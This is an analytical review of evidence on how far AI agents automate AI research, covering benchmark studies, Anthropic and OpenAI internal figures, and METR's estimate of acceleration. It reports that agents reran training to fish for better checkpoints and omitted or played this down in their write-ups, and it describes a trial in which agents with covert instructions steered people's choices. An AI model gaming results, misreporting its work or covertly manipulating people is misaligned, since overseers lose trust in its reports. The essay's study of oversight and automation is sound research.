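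Review did not fix this problem. The agents sent their drafts to other AI systems, and in fifteen rounds their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper made clear how little it showed. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Better checking would have added little, because the agents needed the judgment to recognize which objection was fatal and start over. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the underlying weakness is a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of a conclusion.

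A simple rule would catch some misread results but not others. The strongest human runs in TasteVal began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could not tell a small improvement from luck. A rule requiring repeat runs would catch this. It would not have helped the agent that tested six hand-designed signals for detecting unfamiliar data, found that none worked well, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the step "a huge leap." Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed that those six signals work poorly. The agent's AI reviewer noticed the gap in the argument, but someone still had to work out which experiment could close it.

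Overstated findings are the easiest to catch, because retraining the model on fresh seeds and comparing the write-up with the logs will expose them. Both models in InnovationEval reran almost identical training and kept the best results. If such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a useless method will seem to work. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Both write-ups also made old methods sound new.

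But Owen and Bye point out that those checks take human time. Having another model do them is risky, because Hong found that models ranked their own output above better human work.

Agents don't always exaggerate. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One reviewer complained of writing so "heavily hedged" that it was hard to see what the agent had found. A possible explanation for the difference is that the InnovationEval agents had a number to beat and the others didn't, though the studies also used different models.

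### The case that the gap is closing

Many of the failures come from models that companies have already replaced. Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, has a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, and Opus 5.5's is almost three times as high. If the three-month doubling continued for a year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold. Newer models also stop early less often. Only 21 percent of GPT-5's runs found an improvement after the first 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, compared with 43 percent of Fable 5.1's.

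Models' judgment might also improve without a new generation. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results. It then often predicted an experiment's outcome and listed the conditions under which it would stop one. Its multiplier rose by 38 percent and it cost 53 percent more, but the uncertainty range includes no gain. Companies may not yet be training models for judgment directly. They could start if AI reviewers prove reliable, since a model that can tell good research from bad can provide a training signal for work that no program can score. The two rejected papers don't show whether the reviewers have that ability, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have got both right.

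When the metric was withheld in TasteVal, both models lost roughly the same proportion of their multiplier, so there is no sign that progress is slower without a clear score. This is perhaps the most important evidence for the optimists, though it covers only two models and four tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also find improvement on work that is hard to score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier pace.

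Models are improving more slowly on other measures of judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise, and on the current trend they would close 90 percent of it by about 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn also attribute most of the progress on their tasks to better tuning and moderately difficult adaptations of known methods, so the trend could slow if further gains require new ideas. Hong's November tests included some of the newest public models, and these still didn't meet the standard for employees.

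The largest gap in the evidence is in how well models choose problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the probability that better research taste alone would make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51 to 88 percent. That calculation assumes that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they get better at choosing experiments. But people chose the problem in TasteVal, in InnovationEval and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so none of the three shows how fast models are improving at that skill. Companies may not have much data on this either, because people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*.

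Agents may be able to speed up progress without being good at open-ended research, by improving things that are easy to measure. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to keep making AI systems more efficient, a goal where success is easy to verify, but they doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress.

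## What AI companies report about automation of their own research

Outsiders can only guess how much of the work at leading AI companies is already done by agents, but the companies have logs, and two of them published figures in the fall of 2026. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company concerned with AI's effects on society. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) the same month and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. Also in November, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models.

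### What a company could measure

In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They cover the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research process. The table sorts the main metrics and, for illustration, matches them with published figures that come close to them.

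| What it shows | Metrics from Chan and colleagues | Similar published figures |
|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | Tests on research tasks; randomized trials comparing people and AI | Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step |
| What AI does in practice | Staff surveys; researchers' use of time; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Anthropic's automation levels; OpenAI's success rates and data on researchers' time |
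| Where the resources go | Headcount; division of compute; share of spending that goes to capital | Anthropic's division of compute; OpenAI's agent use relative to labor costs |
| How well people keep control | Agents' permissions; incidents of subversion; later checks on whether oversight worked | Anthropic's counts of blocked and flagged agent actions |

Chan and colleagues argue that the metrics are most useful in combination. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in its work, a company has more reason to worry than if only one of these had changed. They also note that randomized trials take much more effort than surveys or benchmarks. Most published figures are counts or classifications of work that staff were doing anyway, so they describe the work well but are weak evidence of what AI has added to it.

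### How Anthropic arrives at 26 percent

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level from 0 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

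As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research work (level 4), up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work is at level 3, "AI collaborates," or higher, which puts about two thirds at level 3 itself. Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, so the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it leads.

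A list drawn from thousands of real tasks is less likely to miss unglamorous work than one brainstormed by outsiders, but it overrepresents work that leaves a written record. Much of the communication that Owen's interviewees described was informal, and a team may choose a research direction in conversation without recording it in Slack. If the records miss many such decisions, and people still make most of them, the 26 percent figure is too high.

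Using Claude to rate Claude is a bigger concern. One model applying one set of criteria is probably more consistent than the nine contributors to ZGCM-1, who often disagreed about the same work. But it could also be consistently wrong, and a second Claude model may not detect the first one's errors. An easy check would be to have people rate a random sample of the categories without seeing Claude's ratings.

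The rise since February is probably too large to be just an error in the ratings, though the cutoff between levels 3 and 4 may make it look more sudden than it was. A task crosses that cutoff when people stop directing the work closely and start supervising it. Many tasks could cross within a few months, after one good model or one change in company habits. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He may be right, but Claude presumably took over the easier tasks first, and the remaining ones may go more slowly.

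Anthropic has also tested research judgment more directly, by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the test as whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher, but describes the score as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. If the score counts better choices, Claude went from roughly even with the researcher to ahead. If it counts agreement, Claude still differed from the researcher more than a third of the time. The difficult points may also be ones where the researcher chose badly, which would make the human choice easier to beat.

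### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI also uses Epoch AI's task list, but to measure how often agents succeed. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

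The differences between kinds of work are just as large. EconoTimes reports 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The second figure is surprisingly low, given how well agents do on kernel benchmarks. This may be because a kernel can be tested alone, while serving code has to fit into a large system that is already running. The tasks may also differ in length, which would explain part of the gap.

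A 79 percent success rate may still be too low to let an agent monitor a training run unsupervised. If its failures were independent, the agent would complete five monitoring tasks in a row only about 31 percent of the time. For serving code, a 25 percent success rate can still be useful if the code is easy to test.

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier go through sessions in which researchers used agents, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The published rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks' results are probably hard to check, so the rates describe the more checkable part of the work. If the classifier could settle the outcome of 50 tasks out of 100, and agents completed 23 of those, the reported rate would be 46 percent, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 23 to 73 percent.

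Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The success rate overstates what agents could do with the remaining tasks if researchers delegate only those they expect to work. But if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the rate will understate the improvement. OpenAI reports that its researchers are delegating more higher-level and longer tasks, so the doubling since March may understate progress.

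Some less formal evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers have presumably found help elsewhere, and this change in behavior is more convincing than a survey answer about usefulness. However, the evidence only covers infrastructure problems, where a researcher can quickly tell whether the advice worked.

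### Human direction and the supply of chips

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But an agent that can do some tasks of that length can still fail, or need help, on most tasks that take less than a day. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first report involved at least one human intervention. People also decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

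Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every human workday in mid-August, and 5.7 by November. But the value of an hour of running time varies. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about 110,000 agent workdays, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A few projects like that could multiply the ratio without improving any AI model. Pistillo and colleagues consider such measures saturated or close to it.

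OpenAI also sorted the tokens that its agents produced by type of work. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This is consistent with people still setting the direction, but token counts are a poor measure of influence. A plan may fill one page and the code that carries it out ten thousand lines, so agents could influence planning considerably while producing very few tokens for it.

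Agents also need chips, so they compete with experiments for them, as Owen's interviewees had expected. In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with use of OpenAI's coding agent and reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown significantly. Its data therefore can't separate the effect of compute from that of agents.

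Better evidence of how scarce chips are comes from August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. Where that is so, an agent adds little by proposing more experiments, though it could add a lot by picking better ones.

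Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. If people responded faster, Claude could use some of that time to work, but the extra work would also require chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures show whether AI research as a whole is going faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious attempt by outsiders to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during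 the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. METR estimates that the AECI score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the earlier period, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

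Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The index also has no natural unit, so twice as many points per year doesn't necessarily mean twice as much progress in any other sense. The evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it provides little information about whether models' research judgment is improving at the same pace.

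METR's view of the cause is more tentative. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI alone would have brought it to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8.

The same calculation gives about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and about 2.6 with its high figure of 3. The guess applies to October 2026. The faster growth began a year earlier, when Claude led almost none of the work, and METR thinks other factors influenced growth then.

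Tasks that Claude leads can't explain most of a doubling today either. Even if they made up 26 percent of working hours and needed no human time, people could do the same work only about 1.35 times as fast, so most of the gain would have to come from work that people still direct. METR reached a similar conclusion from the inside. According to Globaia's summary, it attributes the speedup mainly to AI helping researchers and finds that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life." Partial automation may therefore matter more for the current pace than the tasks at level 4.

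Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. Mowshowitz takes the redactions as a sign that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The analysis of bottlenecks is redacted too, so readers have to trust METR's statement that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. That finding would be important because the Forethought interviewees expected compute to be such a bottleneck.

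METR's estimate is more credible than a company's own because the METR team, by Mowshowitz's account, hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and because METR has a record of criticizing Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about what Anthropic's models could do. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, the survey's sample was too small, its questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

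### What a company-wide share can hide

Anthropic reports a single company-wide share of work led by AI. Pistillo and colleagues object that such a figure can make it hard to see a closed loop, a line of research in which AI leads every task, from choosing the experiments to interpreting them. If a company has a hundred equally large lines of research and AI goes from leading none of the work in one of them to leading all of it, the company-wide share rises by only one percentage point. The share could rise by the same amount if AI took over a few scattered tasks, but only the closed loop produces research that no person directs closely.

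This objection applies even though Claude isn't fully autonomous anywhere, because Pistillo and colleagues count a loop as closed once every task is at level 4, where a person still approves the result. They doubt that the person always decides independently. In a trial they cite, AI agents had covert instructions to favor one option, and the people working with them chose it 86 percent of the time.

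One Anthropic project has already come close to a closed loop. Agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a person was setting the direction. That role matters a great deal, so the loop was still open. The company-wide share of 26 percent does not show that any project has come this close.

Publishing a level for each category of task wouldn't show which lines of research AI leads throughout, so companies would also need the flag that Pistillo and colleagues propose for them. Each of Anthropic's 378 categories covers a kind of task that occurs in many projects. A category such as debugging could be at level 3 on average while AI leads all the debugging in one project and little of it in another. To find closed loops, a company would have to sort its tasks by project, which Anthropic may be able to do because it took its tasks from real work records.

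How much a closed loop matters depends on what the agents in it can do. An agent that only makes kernels faster affects how efficiently a model runs, while one that designs architectures and alignment methods could shape what the next model is like. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose reporting how much compute agents can use for experiments without asking permission, and what access they have to training runs and evaluations. A team that closes a loop on a small budget can't quickly do much harm or much good.

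A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog argues that the fraction of work that AI does is nearly useless as a measure, because AI changes which work a company does. If people take on extra work only because agents make it easy, the AI share rises even though nobody has handed over any of the old work. Anthropic's sample comes from one month, so comparing it with a later sample would mix this effect with the automation of existing work. Rating the July 2026 tasks again each year would separate the two, at least until the list became too outdated to be useful.

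### Interests and mandatory reporting

A company that sells coding agents and wants investors has a reason to report that its agents do a lot of research. Anthropic, for example, stated in a November filing with the US securities regulator that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." But that definition is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the company also has some reason not to find that it has crossed it.

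Anthropic's August risk report may be an example of the second interest. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

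Because these interests could bias the figures in different directions, it makes more sense to trust each figure according to how hard it would be to distort than to discount them all. A count of chips or support requests leaves little room for interpretation. Automation levels and success rates leave more, because the company chooses the categories, the cutoffs and the AI judge. An estimate of the overall speedup leaves the most. Even so, these data come from actual work at frontier companies, which no benchmark or interview study can offer, and bias alone probably can't explain the largest changes in them.

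Reporting is voluntary for now, and each company picks its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues note that in November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. They want a federal task force to write a common standard and independent examiners to check what companies submit. They doubt that voluntary access will be enough, partly because a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through METR's assessment.

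OpenAI writes that it and other developers should be required to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for.

Deciding what companies should have to report is harder. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, possibly with industry-wide averages published, to protect trade secrets. Such averages would hide closed loops even more than a company-wide share does, so a regulator would need the detailed figures even if the public didn't get them. A law would also have to specify which measures companies use. Anthropic and OpenAI work from the same task list, but Anthropic reports who leads the work and OpenAI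 reports how often agents succeed, and neither figure can be converted into the other. If both companies published both measures, regulators could see whether they hand over the tasks that agents do well or just the ones that nobody has time to check.

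## Where the classifications agree and disagree, task by task

There is no formula for converting interview labels, autonomy levels and success rates into one another, but the table compares them on eight tasks. Parentheses give the reason for a rating if that reason is checkability, compute cost or research judgment. An empty cell means there is no rating.

Each column is based on a different question. Owen labeled how easily AI could take over each task. The researchers in the Forethought interviews assumed that AI already had every employee's skills, and described what would then go faster or better. The *ZGCM-1* team rated how independently its own agents worked, from L1 to L5, but did not publish its reasons for the ratings. The last column draws on benchmarks, newer tests of research judgment and OpenAI's logs.

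| Task | Owen | Forethought | *ZGCM-1* | Tests and company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Easier (checkability) | Faster, but little gain for large runs | | Agents still fail some research bugs |
| Experiment implementation | Easier | Coding faster, running not (compute cost) | L4 | Strong (checkability) |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Room for gains, but tests need chips (compute cost) | L3 | Strong on single kernels (checkability), weak on serving code |
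| Monitoring runs | Easier | Better, because AI can watch constantly | L4 | 79% success at OpenAI |
| Data curation | Creating a dataset easier, improving one unclear | Room for gains, but tests need chips (compute cost) | L3 | Tests use small models only (compute cost) |
| Choosing experiments | Unclear (judgment) | Anything from small to very large gains (judgment) | L4 | Best model ahead of experts where a score exists (checkability) |
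| Analyzing results | Harder (judgment) | Faster | L4 | Weak in open-ended research (judgment) |
| Setting direction | Harder (judgment) | Better | Only at L5 | |

The four L4 entries are really one rating, because the ZGCM team put designing, launching, monitoring and analyzing experiments into a single category.

### Code first, direction last

The studies broadly agree that AI takes over writing and running code before it takes over deciding what to work on. All eight of Owen's participants expected this. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues described a path on which AI first gets good at programming, then works more and more independently until it can make discoveries. Toner and colleagues put engineering on the lowest rung of their ladder and strategy on the highest. According to a summary by gentic.news, Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself*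 similarly says that the company's staff still have an advantage over AI in choosing which problems matter and noticing when an approach is a dead end.

These studies are not fully independent evidence, since the interviewees work in one field and read the same papers. But the ZGCM team's ratings come from experience with actual agents, and they follow the same order. Eight of the nine contributors rated experimentation L4 or above, and none rated architecture or learning algorithms above L3.

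There is much less agreement about how long the gap between coding and direction-setting will last. One researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is close to being good at AI research too. Others in the study thought that would take a conceptual breakthrough.

The order is also a poor guide to speed. Field and colleagues describe three stages: AI speeds up researchers, then handles parts of projects by itself, then runs whole research cycles. One participant imagined coding five times as fast in the first stage and working three to five times as fast in the second. Evidently the stages differ in who directs the work, and a company could gain a lot of speed without leaving the first.

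The order of tasks from easiest to hardest to automate is also clearer at the ends than in the middle. On *TasteVal*, the best model used compute more efficiently than human experts when choosing experiments for a problem someone else had set. OpenAI's agents failed about three out of four tasks that involved writing inference and serving code. These results use different measures, so they don't prove that planning is now easier than programming. But Owen's participants all expected coding to be easier for AI than planning, and that no longer holds in every case.

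### Bugs with and without an error message

Owen calls debugging easy because a researcher can check a fix by running the program again. This works when the bug made the program crash, but if the program ran to the end and produced a wrong number, a second run without errors doesn't show whether the fix was right.

P5 described a way to find such faults. The researcher first trains on a single machine, without splitting up the work, and compares the outcome with a known result or expected behavior. Then the researcher tries a model design that has worked before and adds one new element at a time until the problem returns. An agent could follow this procedure, which should work well for code that has to reproduce a known result. But a new experiment may have nothing to compare with. In NVIDIA's tests, for example, the faulty version of the SOAP optimizer recovered by itself in a small model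 and diverged only at 8 billion parameters.

Forethought's interviewees used "bug" more broadly still. One counted misguided questions as bugs, which makes debugging overlap with choosing experiments. They expected less benefit from removing only ordinary coding errors. That would help most in areas like reinforcement learning, where such errors are common, but it wouldn't speed up running or analyzing experiments.

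The disagreement about debugging comes from the size of the task. A task list could separate crashes, wrong results where the right answer is known, and wrong results where it isn't. AI will probably take over fixing them in that order.

### Faster code

Owen's participants had mixed opinions about performance engineering, yet it is a popular subject for benchmarks. P8 described the work as writing a correct first version, timing it, finding out what is slow and trying again. This helps explain the popularity, since an agent can keep repeating these steps because a program checks every attempt.

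METR's tests include a task of this kind. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the task is to write custom kernels that speed up a tool for testing trades on past data, without losing functionality, and it takes human programmers about eight hours. GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people around three hours, while Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer set of tasks. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from timing, because Owen's participants were judging the models of 2024.

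The remaining difference is again task size. Owen describes performance engineering as usually involving changes to a mature codebase, whereas a benchmark kernel is self-contained. This is consistent with OpenAI's low success rate on serving code.

The ZGCM team's rating for kernels lies in between. Six of nine contributors chose L4, but the team settled on L3, where a person approves consequential hardware-specific changes. *ZGCM-1* also lists automatic kernel optimization among its future plans, so L3 looks more accurate. A reasonable label for 2026 would be "easier" for a single kernel and still "unclear" for a large system.

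### Cleaning data and choosing a mixture

Owen's classification does not list data work separately. Creating a dataset counts as prototype engineering, which is easier to automate, and improving one counts as performance engineering, where the ease of automation is unclear. Only two participants singled out data work as promising for automation. P5 noted that neither sample task covered it, although it takes up a lot of researchers' effort.

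The ZGCM team rated data cleaning L3, but its account shows why one label doesn't fit the task. An agent writes and runs filtering scripts, then revises them until the data meets criteria that a person has set. A program can check nearly all of this work. At L4, the agent would have to develop the criteria itself and test them by their effect on a trained model, which requires chips as well as judgment.

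To choose a data mixture, the team trained models with 0.3 billion parameters on about 30 billion tokens each. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each run takes about 1/3,400 of the compute used for the final model's general pretraining, which makes a search feasible. But one Forethought interviewee said that testing changes to data, architectures and optimizers still requires compute, and the mixture that does best in small tests may not be best at full size.

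Even a clear measurement can leave researchers with a choice. The team sorted texts by the complexity of their vocabulary so that the model would see simple ones before difficult ones. This method takes little compute, but in code and mathematics it mostly picks up boilerplate rather than difficulty, so the team left those texts out of the sorting. In a trial, the model's error on mathematics fell from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte, while its error on general text rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The team accepted this trade-off because it wanted a model that was good at mathematics, but a team building a general assistant could reasonably have rejected it.

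### Reading results

Owen calls analyzing results hard to automate, while the Forethought interviewees expected it to speed up. Both sets of interviews date from 2024, so newer models can't explain the difference. The two groups answered different questions. Owen's participants predicted whether AI would have the necessary skill. Forethought told its participants to assume that it would, and asked what faster thinking would then achieve. Both answers could be right, because analysis could be hard to automate and still go very quickly once AI can do it.

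Some kinds of analysis are much easier than others. P2 described going through a model's answers on a test and finding that the model got half of one subtask right and that a single behavior caused most of the errors. An agent can do much of this by sorting and counting. Deciding whether a set of measurements supports a conclusion is harder.

*ZGCM-1* happens to contain a good example. The team estimates that its model reached a given loss about 4.2 times as fast as it would have with a standard recipe. To get this figure, it multiplied four separate gains:

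1.4 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2.

The factor of 1.8 is for using the Muon optimizer instead of AdamW. Wen and colleagues, who tuned every optimizer with equal care, found no speedup above 1.4. With 1.4 in place of 1.8, the total falls to 3.2. The last factor comes from exploratory tests, and multiplying the four assumes that the gains don't overlap. The arithmetic is correct, and no program would report an error if an assumption were wrong.

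The newer tests support Owen's label for this harder kind of analysis. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, an agent found that six signals worked poorly and concluded that no signal would work. The ZGCM ratings are the main evidence against the label. Under the team's criteria, an L3 agent refers consequential interpretations to people. The eight contributors who rated experimentation above L3 therefore implied that agents can interpret results by themselves, unless they were thinking of other parts of that broad category.

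### Architecture as a search

One professor told Field and colleagues that a PhD student's work was an enormous search through training settings. Designing a model's architecture can also look like a search, and Owen cites 2016 work that used reinforcement learning to search for architectures. But the ZGCM team rated architecture design L2, the lowest level it assigned to anything.

The team's own criteria partly reconcile these views. They also treat design as a search, but at L2 people still decide where to look.

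That decision matters because attention designs are expensive to train. Of the six the team compared, the fastest processed 9,566 tokens per second on each GPU, so training it on 10 billion tokens took about 290 GPU-hours. At that speed, training a hundred designs would take 29,000 GPU-hours, or $58,000 at $2 an hour. A hundred ten-minute experiments in Auto-Research Arena take fewer than 17 GPU-hours, so an agent can search there with little judgment. To compare attention designs, it needs a good idea of which six to try.

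The comparison of scores wasn't completely fair either, because the six designs had different numbers of parameters. The professor's description fits best when someone has already chosen the candidates, each one takes few resources to test, and the comparison is fair. The ZGCM team was rating the whole task, including the work needed to meet those conditions.

### Running an experiment and paying for it

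Running experiments looks easy in the ZGCM ratings and in OpenAI's success rates for monitoring, yet most of the Forethought interviewees considered the running time of experiments the main limit on progress. The results differ because the ratings and success rates measure labor, while the interviewees were talking about how long the chips take to run the experiments.

ZGCM-1 has 7.39 billion parameters, and its general pretraining used 4.19 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. At the team's usual speed of 585 trillion operations per second on each GPU, that is roughly 88,000 GPU-hours. Even an agent that launched and supervised the run perfectly would save almost none of those hours.

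An agent could still prevent some waste by catching faults early. One fault cut the speed to 554 trillion operations per second, and would have added about 5,000 GPU-hours to training if nobody had noticed it for the whole run. But catching faults can't make the run faster than it would have been without them.

The Forethought interviewees disagreed about how much it would help to manage GPUs better. One thought companies already use them so efficiently that there was little left to gain. Another expected large gains if AI could solve the communication problems of human companies, where executives can hold up information and teams may pursue work of doubtful value. Solving those problems is a different task from submitting jobs to a cluster, though both could be classified as "allocating compute."

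### One task, three ranks

Changing the criterion can move a task from the top of a ranking almost to the bottom. In a hypothetical company deciding which of the eight tasks to hand over to agents first, the rank of monitoring runs would depend on the criterion the company used.

Monitoring comes first if the company starts with the tasks that need the least research judgment, but drops to about fourth, behind implementation, performance engineering and debugging, if it starts with those that are easiest to check. A researcher can confirm a repair by looking at the job's speed, but can't easily confirm that an agent monitoring the job hasn't overlooked something.

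If the company starts with the tasks where a mistake wastes the least compute, monitoring drops to seventh, ahead only of setting direction. At $2 per GPU-hour, a fault that an agent misses for eight hours costs the company $16 on one GPU and $160,000 on a cluster of 10,000.

The three ranks for monitoring average out to fourth, which would be poor advice for almost anyone. A university group with a few GPUs should probably automate monitoring first, while a company with a huge cluster should be more careful about automating it, even if both use the same agent.

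### Owen's ratings and forecasts after two years

The forecasts in Owen's interviews run to about 2029, so less than half of the forecast period has passed. The table compares these forecasts and Owen's own ratings with the evidence up to late 2026.

| Rating or forecast from 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Automation will come through coding, not hypotheses or analysis (all eight) | Agents write most code; people still set direction | Held |
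| Monitoring runs is easier | 79% success at OpenAI | Held |
| Debugging is easier | Fewer OpenAI researchers seek help with infrastructure; some research bugs defeat agents | Held for simpler bugs |
| Analyzing results is harder | Agents draw unsupported conclusions | Held |
| Performance engineering is unclear | Strong on kernels, weak on serving code | Too cautious for kernels |
| Detailed planning is unclear | Best model ahead of experts on set problems | Too cautious where a score exists |
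| AI will do little for research (two participants) | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI | Too cautious |
| Better assistants, but few fully automated tasks (four participants) | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work and does none of it fully autonomously | Too cautious about agents, right about full automation |
| Agents will run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of the work (two participants) | Agents can do this for many well-defined tasks | First part largely true; second part open |
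| High-level planning is harder | No test lets a model choose the problem | Cannot yet judge |

Owen's participants mostly predicted the order in which tasks would be automated, but they underestimated the pace. The two most optimistic participants have been the most accurate so far. P7 expected people to describe what they want in plain language while a model manages the code and runs the experiments, and much of this has happened in half the forecast time. P7 also thought the model might manage the next large training run. The ZGCM team's agents did some of that work for a small model, but at OpenAI people still decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

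We can't yet say whether AI has automated half of researchers' work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's 26 percent figure comes from a sample of tasks, and those tasks may not take up 26 percent of anyone's working hours.

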